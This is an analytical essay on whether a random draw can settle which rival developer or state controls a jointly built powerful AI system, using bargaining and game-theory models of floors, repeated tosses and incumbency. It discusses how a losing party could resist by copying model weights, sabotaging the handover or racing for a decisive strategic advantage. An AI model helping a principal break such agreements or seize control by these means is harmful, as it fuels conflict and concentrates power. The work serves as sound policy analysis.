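# Enforcing a lottery for control of AI when the losers have powerful AI of their own

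## What a lottery for control of AI asks of the loser

A lottery for control is a way to settle who directs a powerful AI system when the parties with a claim on it want incompatible things. They agree beforehand on a random procedure, such as a coin toss, and on each party's odds, and the winner decides what the system does. Schools assign scarce places by lottery, and many countries have chosen conscripts the same way, but in those cases a state can compel the losers to accept the result. Rival states have no such authority above them, and rival companies have one only as far as a government is willing and able to step in.

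Suppose two AI developers, A and B, have jointly built a system more capable than anything either owns separately. A wants to release it to the public immediately. B wants to keep it in-house and use it only for medical research and for repairing weaknesses in other software. After months of argument they agree to toss a coin, and B loses. B still has its data centres, its researchers and its own frontier models (models at or near the best that anyone has built).

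A and B are *principals*, parties whose wishes an AI system is meant to serve. A principal can also be a state or a group of people. Principals might choose to flip a coin because control is hard to divide. For example, B cannot hold back a model that A has already released. Some would also prefer a chance of full control to a guaranteed share, particularly if their plan is worth little unless the system follows it in full.

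More obedient AI would not solve this problem. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey of how interacting AI systems can fail, point out that aligning each system with its own principal does not prevent conflict when the principals' interests diverge. If B decides to resist the lottery's result, an AI that is perfectly loyal to B will help.

### Agreement, draw, handover, rule

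A lottery for control has four stages, and a party's options change from one to the next.

The principals make the agreement before either knows who will win. They set the odds, the random procedure, what the winner may do with the AI, and what, if anything, the loser keeps. At this stage, each can reject the deal, hold out for better odds, exaggerate its own strength, or sign with no intention of accepting a loss.

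The draw is the random event that decides which principal gets control. It may last only a second, but a party with access to the coin, or to the computer used in its place, can try to rig it. Afterward, a party that dislikes the result can allege that someone else rigged the draw.

Handover is when the winner takes control, which may be weeks or months after the draw. Controlling an AI system requires the model's weights (the file of numbers that training produced), the passwords that let someone run or alter it, the computers it runs on, and the people who know how to operate them. Somebody has to give up each of these, and until that happens B can delay its part of the transfer, copy the weights, damage equipment, speed up work on its own next model, or demand something in return for its cooperation. A can also use the prospect of control to press for things that the agreement never gave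 it.

Once the winner, A, is in power, B can still resist with whatever A has not seized or become strong enough to withstand. But if the agreement promised B anything for the time A rules, A now decides whether B gets it, and A may be more tempted to cheat than B.

### The running example and the compliance test

Let control of the AI be worth 1 to whichever principal has it, and let having no control be worth 0. Suppose that either side can reject the agreement and contest control by force, by sabotage or by racing to build something stronger. All of these count as fighting. Each side wins a fight with probability *p* = 0.5, and fighting destroys a fraction *d* = 0.2 of the value, through wrecked hardware, lost time and so on. A principal's *fighting payoff* is what it can expect if it takes this route:

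*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*) × 0 = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

The two fighting payoffs add up to 0.8, so a fight wastes 0.2 that the parties could have shared. The figures are round numbers for comparing different arrangements, not estimates of any real contest, and nobody has measured *d* for a conflict like this.

The numbers measure how much a party values an outcome. An even chance of control is therefore worth 0.5 to each party, but a guaranteed half of the control may be worth more or less. A cautious party may value it at well over 0.5, while a party whose plan needs the whole system may value it at almost nothing.

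The same test determines whether each arrangement holds: a party complies at a given moment if it then expects at least its fighting payoff from complying. The moment matters because expectations change when the coin lands. The table applies the test to a plain coin toss in which the winner takes everything.

| Moment | A expects from complying | B expects from complying | Fighting payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
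| Before the draw | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 each |
| After the draw (A wins), before handover | 1 | 0 | 0.4 each |
| After handover | 1 | 0 | 0.4 each if the balance of strength holds; lower for B if A has pulled ahead |

Both principals have reason to sign, since the lottery's expected payoff of 0.5 is more than the 0.4 they could expect from a fight. But if B loses the coin toss, it must accept 0 when it could still expect 0.4 from fighting, so B fails the test. Changing the numbers does not easily change this result, because the fighting payoff reaches zero only if B has no chance of winning (*p* = 0) or if fighting would destroy everything (*d* = 1).

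The test counts only what a party expects to get. A principal may also care about its reputation, the law or having given its word. These concerns add to the value of complying and can make up some or all of the missing 0.4.

An agreement is *self-enforcing* if every party prefers to keep it at every stage, with no outside power to compel anyone. On these numbers, the plain coin toss is not self-enforcing, because it creates a *commitment problem*. This is a situation in which all would gain from an agreement, but someone will later want to break it, and the others know this. A coin toss that both sides honoured would give each of them 0.5, compared with 0.4 from a fight, but each knows when it signs that the loser will have reason to back out. The political scientist Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems.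 Hammond and colleagues list commitment and trust problems among seven factors that can lead to failures between AI systems, because parties that cannot make credible promises may miss gains available to both.

The principals can soften the draw with a floor or replace it with a compromise. A *floor* is the minimum share guaranteed to the loser. With a floor of 0.1, B would keep 0.1 after losing and A would have 0.9. A *compromise* is an agreed policy or division that gives every principal a share for certain. A and B might, for instance, split the system's computing time or agree to release the system only to vetted hospitals and security teams. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) recommends compromises between rival states, in the form of early deals to share power.

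### How strong a loser would be

If B's models were years behind everyone else's, its *p* would be close to zero and the problem would be small. Available measurements suggest that serious contenders are much closer than that.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, led the index between then and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

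The seven-week median makes the race look closer than it is, because Epoch counts models rather than companies and treats any rise in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. OpenAI's o1, for example, displaced the company's own o1-mini, which had led for 96 days. Together the two models kept OpenAI in front for 194 days. A principal deciding whether to fight cares how long its rival stays ahead, whichever of the rival's models is leading.

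On a different composite score, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, six laboratories had a model above 50 in July 2026, up from two in early June, according to the company's *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). The top three models came from three laboratories and were within three points of one another. The lead on the index changed again in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

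OpenAI responded on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), OpenAI says Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. The comparison is slightly uneven because Astra's score covers 122 tasks and Fable's covers only 113.

Which developer is ahead also depends on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on a coding benchmark, ahead of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon at 61.2%. On a benchmark of business workflows, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%, followed by Fable 5.2 at 51.4% and GPT-6 Astra at 41.4%. A contest for control would require many skills, and it is hard to name a developer that leads in all of them.

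States are further apart than companies, or were until recently. Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models since 2023 and found that every model at the frontier came from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap may have narrowed since then, because Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026, though one model on one index does not establish a trend.

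Even a principal with no frontier laboratory would have AI to fight with, because some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone with enough computing power can run them. Epoch AI estimates that the best of these open-weight models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months from January to late May 2026. It had earlier found a lag of three months for the period from 2023 to October 2025. The method is generous to open models, since it counts one as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months.

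The average difference in score was eight points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so eight points is roughly seven months of progress. The true gap may be wider, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers cannot tune them for, and the leading closed laboratories do not release everything they have.

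A laboratory that lost the draw would still have the AI models it had withheld from general release. PYMNTS reported that OpenAI limits its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, and that in testing the model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. OpenAI's released models are also powerful. Its own safety assessment, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, places GPT-6.2 Astra at the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. These capabilities would help a loser that tried to sabotage the winner or race it to build more powerful AI.

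None of these measurements gives *p*, because the outcome of a fight would also depend on chips, money and, between states, weapons. Above all, it would depend on the shared system. B's models may be only seven weeks behind A's but far behind the system that the two built together, in which case B's chances could collapse once A takes control of it. Forethought uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let one side take nearly everything, and it warns that a party confident of gaining one has a strong motive to break a sharing deal.

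The figures therefore apply best to the period before handover, when neither side controls the shared system alone. In that period, *p* = 0.5 is a fair assumption for two well-matched laboratories. It is too high for a state seven months behind its rival, and much too high for a group that has only downloaded models. If such a group had a one in ten chance of winning, its payoff from fighting would be 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and a floor of 0.08 would meet the test before handover.

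## The case that a one-time lottery does not hold

The coin toss between A and B breaks down once the result is known, because the loser gets nothing by accepting it and could still expect 0.4 from a fight. Political scientists who study war have long faced the same difficulty. They ask why states fight over a prize when they could settle the matter by a deal or by drawing lots, and their answers help show how much a lottery can safely decide.

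### Fearon on indivisible prizes

War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so there should be some peaceful deal that both prefer. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), gives the example of two sides bargaining over $100. Either can start a war instead, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), and both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

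Fearon then asked what could stop them from agreeing on such a split. They might bluff about their strength or not trust each other to keep the deal. He also considered prizes that only one side can have, such as a throne. The side without the throne gets nothing and may prefer to fight for it. On this account, A and B could fight simply because nobody can divide control of their AI.

Fearon called this explanation "logically tenable" but less compelling than bluffing or distrust. States can usually compensate each other with money or with concessions on another issue, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They could also take turns or draw lots. He noted that Mafia bosses apparently avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families.

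States often find such arrangements impossible in practice. Fearon attributed this more to domestic politics than to the prize itself. A dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne led to the Franco-Prussian War, and probably nobody thought of having the two candidates alternate. Alternating would have broken too many conventions to work domestically.

### Powell's reply

Powell took up Fearon's remark about drawing lots and reached a stronger conclusion, that indivisibility does not explain war even in principle.

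He first models a fight over an indivisible prize as a lottery in which fighting reduces the prize's value by a fraction *d*. If A wins with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is *p*(1 − *d*) of the prize's original value, and B's is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

Now suppose they skip the fight and draw lots with the same odds. A's expected payoff rises to *p* and B's to 1 − *p*, because the draw destroys nothing. In the running example, each side gains 0.1. Both are better off with the draw even if the prize can't be divided, so indivisibility cannot be what prevents a peaceful agreement. Powell concludes that the real obstacle is that they may be unable to commit to accepting the result.

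Powell's argument covers any contest, however complicated, and not just a single battle, as long as both sides have the same information about it. He needs only each side's chance of winning and the share of the prize that the contest would destroy in each case. If the contest would destroy anything, a lottery with the same odds is better for both sides than fighting.

The argument also covers principals who like to gamble. Such a principal might prefer a fight to a guaranteed half of the prize, since a fight could win it everything. But a lottery offers the same chance of winning everything without the damage. Powell credits Fearon with pointing this out.

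Powell compares the problem to arbitration. Two parties to a contract dispute will prefer an arbitrator to a court if their chances of winning are about the same with either, because arbitration is cheaper. But if the arbitrator's decision isn't binding, and the loser can ignore it or go to court anyway, they gain little from arbitration. Likewise, A and B gain little from tossing a coin unless some government is prepared to make the loser comply.

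*TASRA* (2023), a survey of large-scale risks from AI, mentions a military version of the same idea. Some people argue that nations could pit drones against one another to find out who would win a war, without killing anyone. But the defeated nation would still have its army and would have to decide whether to accept the result.

A drone battle has one advantage over a coin toss. If both sides used the drones they would rely on in a real war, the loser would learn something about its chances and might decide that fighting was hopeless. B would learn nothing about its strength from losing a coin toss, so it would have no reason to lower its estimate of its chances in a war.

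Powell assumes that the parties care only about who gets the prize and how much of it survives. In *Causes of War*, a survey of economic models of conflict, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) accept that a coin toss could allocate an indivisible object and that the parties may be unable to bind themselves to the result. They add that pride and ideology can rule out a coin toss altogether. A government that sees control of AI as a matter of national honour might refuse to leave it to chance, even at odds it would otherwise accept, in which case there would be no lottery to enforce.

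### Better odds do not help

A could not secure B's compliance by offering it better odds, because the odds affect whether a principal enters the lottery and how often it loses, but not what it does after losing. A would accept giving B up to a 60% chance of winning, since the remaining 40% chance is worth as much to A as a fight. B would be more willing to sign, but if it lost, it would still have to choose between accepting the result, worth 0, and fighting, worth 0.4.

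B may only need to threaten a fight and ask for a share of the prize, because A would rather concede up to 0.6 than accept its own fighting payoff of 0.4. A broken lottery could therefore lead to new bargaining instead of a war, but in either case the coin would not have settled who gets what.

### How much the draw can decide

The parties can repair the lottery by giving the loser a floor. Nobody knows in advance who will lose, so the agreement needs a floor for each side, at least as large as that side's fighting payoff:

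A's floor ≥ *p*(1 − *d*)

B's floor ≥ (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)

Adding the two gives

A's floor + B's floor ≥ 1 − *d*

The whole prize is worth 1, so without an enforcer at most *d*, the amount a fight would destroy, remains for the parties to allocate by lottery.

In the running example, each side needs a floor of 0.4. The floors use up 0.8 of the prize and leave 0.2 for the draw, so the winner gets 0.6 and the loser gets 0.4. Each side still expects 0.5 before the draw, as with the plain coin toss, but the loser now has no reason to fight. If fighting would destroy nine tenths of the prize (*d* = 0.9), each side's fighting payoff falls to 0.05. The two floors use up only 0.1, and the winner can take 0.95.

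The result follows from a range that Powell works out for ordinary divisions of territory. Both sides prefer a division to war if A's share lies between *p*(1 − *d*) and *p*(1 − *d*) + *d*, a range of width *d*. A lottery between two divisions is safe if both lie inside this range, so the largest safe gamble is between its two ends. In the running example, the ends are shares of 0.4 and 0.6 for A.

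The arithmetic is similar with more than two principals. Three equally strong principals would each have a one in three chance of winning a fight, and with *d* = 0.2 each would need a floor of about 0.27. The three floors again add up to 0.8. The two losers could join forces against the winner, but if their combined chance of winning is two in three, they can expect about 0.53 from fighting, which their floors already give them. If their combined chance were greater than the sum of their separate chances, the floors would be too small.

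### What the result assumes

The derivation assumes a single draw. If the parties expect repeated draws, a loser may accept one result to keep its chance of winning the next. This may be part of why lotteries worked for the Mafia, since there would always be more construction contracts. But control of a very powerful AI may be decided only once.

A second assumption is that the draw does not change the parties' relative strength. If losing the draw immediately cut either principal's chance of winning a fight to one in ten, each would need a floor of only 0.08, leaving 0.84 of the prize for the draw. But a winner that grew much stronger after taking control might withdraw the loser's floor. Powell's wider analysis of shifting power covers this danger.

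The parties must also agree on how strong each is. In Fearon's example, if both sides are certain they would win a war for the $100, each expects $80 from it, and no split can satisfy them both. Smaller disagreements also matter. If A and B each put their own chances at 60%, each will want a floor of 0.48, which leaves only 0.04 for the draw. At 65%, the floors add up to 1.04, more than the whole prize.

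The parties may find it hard to correct these estimates by talking. Baliga and Sjöström explain that a weak party has an incentive to pose as strong if strong parties get better terms. They show that when strength is private information and war is not too costly, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace, even if the parties can sign a binding treaty. AI developers have this kind of private information whenever they keep their best models to themselves. If A cannot tell whether B's chance of winning is 50% or 70%, it must offer a floor of 0.56 to be sure that B will comply, even though 0.4 might be enough.

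Finally, the floor has to be something the parties can divide. If control of the shared system is all or nothing, A would have to compensate B with money, computing power or concessions elsewhere. A floor of 0.4 means giving B something it values at two fifths of full control, and A may not own anything worth that much to B. If the parties can offer only the indivisible prize, they cannot set aside a floor, and the lottery fails as before.

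### When a loser would comply

A supporter of a winner-takes-all draw can reply that the running example makes fighting look too attractive. A fight might be ruinous, the loser might have little chance of winning it, or the loser might be fairly happy with the winner's plans. Each reply changes a different term in the compliance test.

| Situation after the draw | Term that changes | Loser expects from complying | Loser expects from fighting |
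|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | None | 0 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 |
| Fighting is ruinous | *d* rises to 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |
| The loser is the weaker side | Loser's *p* falls to 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| The loser is the stronger side | Loser's *p* rises to 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 |
| The loser values the winner's plan at 0.7 | The payoff from having no control rises from 0 to 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.68 |

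The prospect of ruin helps the lottery most when the loser's only alternative is all-out conflict. A floor of 0.05 is then enough, and a principal concerned about its reputation might comply without one. But B can choose how to fight. Suppose it could sabotage the handover with a one in four chance of gaining control, destroying only a tenth of the prize. Its expected payoff would be 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, more than four times its payoff from all-out conflict. The relevant *d* is the share of the prize destroyed by whichever kind of resistance gives the loser the highest expected payoff, and this may be far smaller than the share a war would destroy.

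The prospect of a ruinous fight also puts pressure on the winner. If a fight would leave A with an expected 0.05, A has good reason to give way when B threatens one. B is less willing to carry out its threat when fighting is this destructive, but A also has more to fear from testing whether B is serious.

The reply that the loser would be too weak to fight works only if the weaker side loses the draw. Suppose that A would win a fight nine times in ten and that the draw has the same odds. B can expect only 0.08 from fighting if it loses the draw, but A can expect 0.72 and will almost certainly refuse to hand over control if it loses. B can see this before it signs. If B wins the draw, which happens one time in ten, it will still have to fight A, so the lottery is worth only 0.1 × 0.08 = 0.008 to B if it always accepts a loss. B would do better to fight from the start and expect 0.08.

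Floors of 0.72 for A and 0.08 for B would solve this problem, but they again add up to 0.8. Unequal strength changes how the parties must divide the guaranteed part of the prize without increasing the part they can leave to chance.

The last reply, that B might value much of what A would do, drops the assumption that a principal without control gets nothing. For example, if A wins and releases the shared system to the public, B can still use it for medical research. Fearon similarly measures the costs of war against what a state could gain by winning, so a state with little to gain faces a high relative cost even if it expects little damage.

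How much B must value A's plan in order to comply depends on whether B would still benefit from it after fighting and losing. Let *v* be the value to B of having A in control. If A would withhold the benefits from B for fighting, B's payoff from fighting remains 0.4, so *v* acts as a floor and B complies if it is at least 0.4.

If A would carry out the same plan after a fight, B has less to fear from losing one. Its fighting payoff becomes

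(1 − *d*)[*p* + (1 − *p*)*v*]

where *p* is now B's own chance of winning. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.2, this equals 0.4 + 0.4*v*, so B complies only if *v* is at least two thirds. If B valued A's plan at 0.5, for instance, it would expect 0.6 from fighting and would fight. A public release is likely to fall under this stricter condition, because A could not easily keep a released system from B.

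Between states, the loser might care most about whether the winner would leave it alone. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure other countries if its AI gave it the power to trample them, and treats respect for their sovereignty as a reasonable demand. A country that expected to keep its territory and laws after losing the draw might value losing at well over 0.4. The United States could also make its restraint conditional on the other country's not fighting, in which case the lower threshold would apply. The other country would still have to believe the promise, and it would have to decide before the United States had the power to break it.

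A lottery needs this kind of goodwill from both principals, since either may lose. B may be content with A's public release, because B could then use the system in its medical research. A may get much less from B's plan, because A would never have the system to release. The lottery could therefore hold if B lost but fail if A lost.

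## The case that a draw can enforce itself

People often settle disputes by tossing a coin with nobody there to enforce the result, and the loser accepts it. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two explanations. Breaking the agreement may hurt the loser immediately, or it may end the loser's chance of winning later tosses. For either reason, the losers of a lottery for control of AI could also accept the result, if the contest is similar enough to the situations where these explanations hold.

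### A toss between two acceptable outcomes

Suppose A and B must each pick one of two technical standards for their joint system. A prefers the first and B the second, but the system will run only if both pick the same one.

| | B picks the first standard | B picks the second standard |
|---|---|---|
| A picks the first standard | A gets 2, B gets 1 | Both get 0 |
| A picks the second standard | Both get 0 | A gets 1, B gets 2 |

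In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (1987), the game theorist Robert Aumann uses these payoffs to illustrate a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a random device suggests an action to each player and no player can expect to gain by departing from the suggestion as long as the others follow theirs.

A fair coin is enough here. On heads both pick the first standard, and on tails both pick the second. If the coin lands heads, B gets 1 by going along and 0 by insisting on the second standard, so B goes along. A faces the same choice after tails. Before the toss, each side's expected payoff is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. If they chose without a common signal, the only stable arrangement that treats them alike would have each pick its own favourite two thirds of the time. Their choices would then match only four times in nine, and each side's expected payoff would be about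 0.67.

A draw can work even better if each side sees only part of the result. In another of Aumann's examples, two players can each yield or stand firm. If both yield, both get 6. If only one yields, it gets 2 and the other gets 7. If neither yields, both get 0. An open coin toss to decide who yields would give each player 4.5 on average. A mediator could instead pick at random among the three outcomes in which somebody yields, and privately tell each player only its own move. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or to stand firm, so it expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from disobeying. Both players obey, and each gets 5 on average. A draw for control can't rely on this for long, because B learns that it has lost when A takes over.

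In *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a review of research on correlated equilibrium, Forges and Ray (2024) report that the vast majority of laboratory subjects follow a mediator's recommendations when experimenters invite them to, but that it is hard to tell why. Some subjects may comply just to be obliging, which a developer with a great deal at stake might not do.

### When fighting beats losing

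If B loses in the game of standards, it gets 1 by accepting the result and 0 by resisting. If B loses a toss for control, it gets 0 by accepting the result and an expected 0.4 by fighting.

Aumann also gives an example, a prisoner's dilemma, in which a coin toss fails for this reason. Two players can each cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator gets 6 and leaves the cooperator with 0. The players could toss a coin for the 6, which would give each 3 on average. But the loser of the toss, who is supposed to cooperate, can get 1 instead of 0 by defecting.

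Whether a contest resembles the first game or the second depends on how bad a fight would be. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) describes two countries that each decide whether to mobilise over disputed territory. If only one mobilises, it takes the territory without a war. When war is worse than giving way, a country does best to hold back if it is sure its rival will mobilise. The two countries could then toss a coin for the territory, and the loser would have no reason to resist. But when the humiliation of giving way is worse than war, both mobilise.

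In the running example, a coin flip would hold in this way only if B's payoff from fighting were below 0, meaning worse for B than having no control at all. A nuclear exchange might be that bad, but B could choose sabotage instead.

Promises are also less credible in a contest for control. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997), players talked before playing simple coordination games. The results supported Aumann's warning that agreements are fragile when players have a strict preference about what their opponent does. When A and B choose between two standards, A wants B to pick the first only if A will pick it too, so B can believe A's announcement. In a contest for control, A wants B to stand down whatever A intends to do. A would promise to honour the toss even if it planned to fight, so B learns little from the promise.

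### Przeworski's repeated toss

A loser who expects another toss has a chance of winning later to protect. The political scientist Adam Przeworski uses this idea to defend elections in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999). He imagines that a coin toss decides who governs, so citizens have no say and rulers have no votes to earn. He argues that the prospect of taking turns could still keep the peace.

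In his model, the winners of each toss govern for a term and take more than half of the prize, and the losers get the rest. The losers decide whether to accept this or rebel. The winners decide whether to toss again when their term is up. Both comply if each expects more from carrying on than from violence:

- For the losers, their small share now plus the value of their chances in later tosses must be more than they could expect from rebelling.
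- For the winners, their large share now plus the value of their later chances must be more than they could expect from keeping power and provoking a rebellion.

Przeworski does not assign numbers to these values. Suppose control of the AI is worth 1 in each period, and let *D* be the *discount factor*, the weight a party gives to the next period relative to the present one. If *D* = 0.8, control in the next period is worth 0.8 today. A party may have a low *D* because it is impatient or because it doubts there will be another toss.

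Permanent control is then worth

1 + *D* + *D*² + … = 1/(1 − *D*)

Suppose that the winner of a fight keeps control for good and that fighting destroys a fifth of its value, as before. With an even chance of winning, B's fighting payoff is

0.5 × 0.8 × 1/(1 − *D*) = 0.4/(1 − *D*)

If the winner of each toss takes everything, a loser that complies gets 0 in this period and expects 0.5 in every later one. Those later periods are worth 0.5*D*/(1 − *D*) today. B therefore complies if

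0.5*D*/(1 − *D*) ≥ 0.4/(1 − *D*)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *D*) leaves 0.5*D* ≥ 0.4, so *D* must be at least 0.8.

If the winner takes only 0.8, B gets 0.2 now. It still expects 0.5 in each later period, the average of 0.8 and 0.2. The condition becomes

0.2 + 0.5*D*/(1 − *D*) ≥ 0.4/(1 − *D*)

Multiplying by (1 − *D*) gives 0.2 − 0.2*D* + 0.5*D* ≥ 0.4, or 0.3*D* ≥ 0.2, so *D* must be at least 2/3.

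By the same calculation, the smallest floor that keeps a loser from fighting is (0.4 − 0.5*D*)/(1 − *D*) for each value of *D* up to 0.8.

| Weight on the next period (*D*) | Smallest floor for the loser | Largest share for the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no next toss) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2/3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is the one-time lottery, and each later row shows how much of the floor the prospect of another toss can replace.

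A longer term lowers *D*. If B weights each year at 0.95 of the year before, *D* is about 0.81 for a four-year term and about 0.77 for a five-year term. B would accept a winner-takes-all toss every four years but not every five.

### Whether the winner tosses again

Now suppose that A won and has reached the end of its term. If A holds a fair toss and both sides honour it, A can expect 0.5 in each period from then on. If A refuses, B fights. Let *q* be A's chance of winning that fight after a term in control. A is willing to hold the toss if

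0.5/(1 − *D*) ≥ 0.8*q*/(1 − *D*)

Both options start at the same moment, so the discount factor cancels, leaving *q* ≤ 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A began with a 50% chance of winning a fight, and the arrangement can survive only if a term in control raises that chance to no more than 62.5%.

Even this may be too generous, because A could hold the toss, keep control if it wins, and fight if it loses. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2015) makes the same observation about rulers who are free to ignore results. They lose nothing by holding an election, so what matters is whether they leave after losing one. If A loses a winner-takes-all toss, it gets 0 for a term and expects 0.5 per period afterward. It leaves only if 0.5*D* ≥ 0.8*q*, so *q* can be at most 0.625*D*. With *D* = 0.9, the limit is about 0.56. With *D* = 0.8, it is 0.5, so A would fight if holding office gave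 it any advantage.

Incumbency might also tilt the toss itself. Przeworski's model lets the chance *e* that the current holder wins the next toss differ from a half. Let *W* be the value of having just won a winner-takes-all toss and *L* the value of having just lost one:

*W* = 1 + *D*[*eW* + (1 − *e*)*L*]

*L* = *D*[(1 − *e*)*W* + *eL*]

Solving these for *L* and comparing it with 0.4/(1 − *D*) shows that the loser complies if *D* ≥ 2/(3 − *e*). With a fair toss, the threshold is again 0.8. Przeworski reports that sitting presidents who run again win two thirds of the time. If *e* were two thirds, *D* would have to be at least 0.86, and if *e* were 0.9, at least 0.95.

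Political scientists disagree about whether an incumbent's advantage always weakens such a system. In Fearon's *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2011), citizens may rebel against a ruler. Bidner and colleagues explain that a ruler in that model gives up office only if he has a good enough chance of winning it back, so a strong incumbent advantage is harmful, as it is for the loser in the running example. In their own model, the threat comes from coups by members of the regime. A larger advantage makes office more valuable to whoever seizes it, so a ruler who ignored a defeat would have more reason to fear a coup and may be more willing to leave. This effect would matter for A and B only if a more valuable prize made B more likely to attack, or to succeed, after A skipped a toss.

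### Whether the loser would punish a skipped toss

The calculation so far assumes that B fights if A refuses to toss again. Bidner and colleagues doubt that such a threat would be carried out. They argue that once a ruler has ignored the coin, both sides would do better by returning to the agreement than by carrying out the punishment. In their terms, the arrangement is not *renegotiation-proof*.

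In the running example, suppose that A skips one toss, keeps control for another term, and offers to hold the next toss on schedule. If B accepts, it gets 0 for a term and then expects 0.5 per period. B gets the same from accepting an ordinary loss, so if *D* is at least 0.8, B prefers to accept the skipped toss too. The patience that leads B to accept ordinary losses also makes B easy to cheat, at least while B believes that A will hold the next toss.

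Bidner and colleagues think that voters solve this problem in a way that a coin toss does not. In their model, voters take a ruler's refusal to leave as a sign that he is a tyrant and never elect him again, so he cannot return to the old arrangement even if his rivals would let him. Even then, he leaves only if ruling without elections would expose him to constant coups. When two developers toss a coin, nobody plays the voters' role unless the developers' employees, customers or governments would turn against the one that ignored the result.

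### Why toss a coin at all?

Przeworski raises an objection to his own argument. If only the threat of violence makes the parties comply, they could skip the coin toss and divide the prize according to their strength. He answers that no contract can cover every situation, so whoever runs the government has *residual control*, the power to decide whatever the agreement does not specify. A permanent ruler could use that power to weaken its rivals, and it could not credibly promise not to. Przeworski writes that this "would generate increasing returns to power" and undermine the contract.

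A and B might agree to share the joint system's computing time equally, with A in charge of running it. The contract might not cover who may study an unexpected new ability, or whose engineers may see the results of security tests. If A settles these questions in its own favour, B may keep its half of the computing time while its chance of winning a fight falls from 0.5 to 0.3. B's payoff from fighting would then be 0.24, and A could reopen negotiations over the division.

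Side payments cannot fully make up for this. Bidner and colleagues point out that a leader can appoint a powerful deputy but can also dismiss him, so some of the leader's power always stays with the office. In Przeworski's solution, the parties fix what they can in a constitution, including the winner's share and each side's odds, and a random draw determines who holds the remaining power for the next term.

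His argument applies to a compromise that puts one party permanently in charge. It is weaker against an arrangement in which A and B must agree on every question the contract leaves open, though they might often deadlock.

### What a vote reveals

Przeworski thinks voting helps keep the peace because it gives each side "a reading of chances in the eventual war", so he does not recommend that countries replace elections with coin tosses. If everyone were equally strong and equally armed, a party with 60% of the vote would probably win a fight. The losers would learn from the vote that rebellion is unpromising, and the winners would learn how much resistance to expect if they took too much. Both sides could also learn these things from a drone battle, but not from a coin toss.

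The information could determine whether B complies. Suppose B puts its chance of winning a fight at 0.5 and then learns that it is 0.2. Its payoff from fighting falls from 0.4 to 0.16, so a floor of 0.2 becomes enough for B to comply, even without another toss.

Przeworski accepts that votes no longer indicate who would win a fight when fighting depends on professional armies and technology, though they still show who would rebel and over what. A contest between AI developers would be an extreme case, because chips and models would matter more than the number of supporters.

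Fearon argues that elections on a known calendar also give citizens a public signal to rebel if a ruler suspends or blatantly rigs one. A published schedule of draws could do the same for several losing principals, who might otherwise hesitate to resist alone. It would add less when there is only one loser, as in the running example.

### How long alternation has lasted

The record of real democracies gives some support to the idea that losers of a repeated toss comply when they have a real prospect of winning a later one. Przeworski found that democracies were more likely to fall when one party held over two thirds of the seats in the legislature. They were most stable when the head of government changed every two to five years. Parliamentary democracies had an expected life of 72 years and presidential ones 21, a gap he attributes mainly to the advantage sitting presidents have.

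Income mattered more than any of these. Democracies with an income per person below $1,000 could be expected to last about eight years, and when he wrote, none had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1976, $6,055. People in rich countries may have more to lose from a fight, which would mean a larger *d*.

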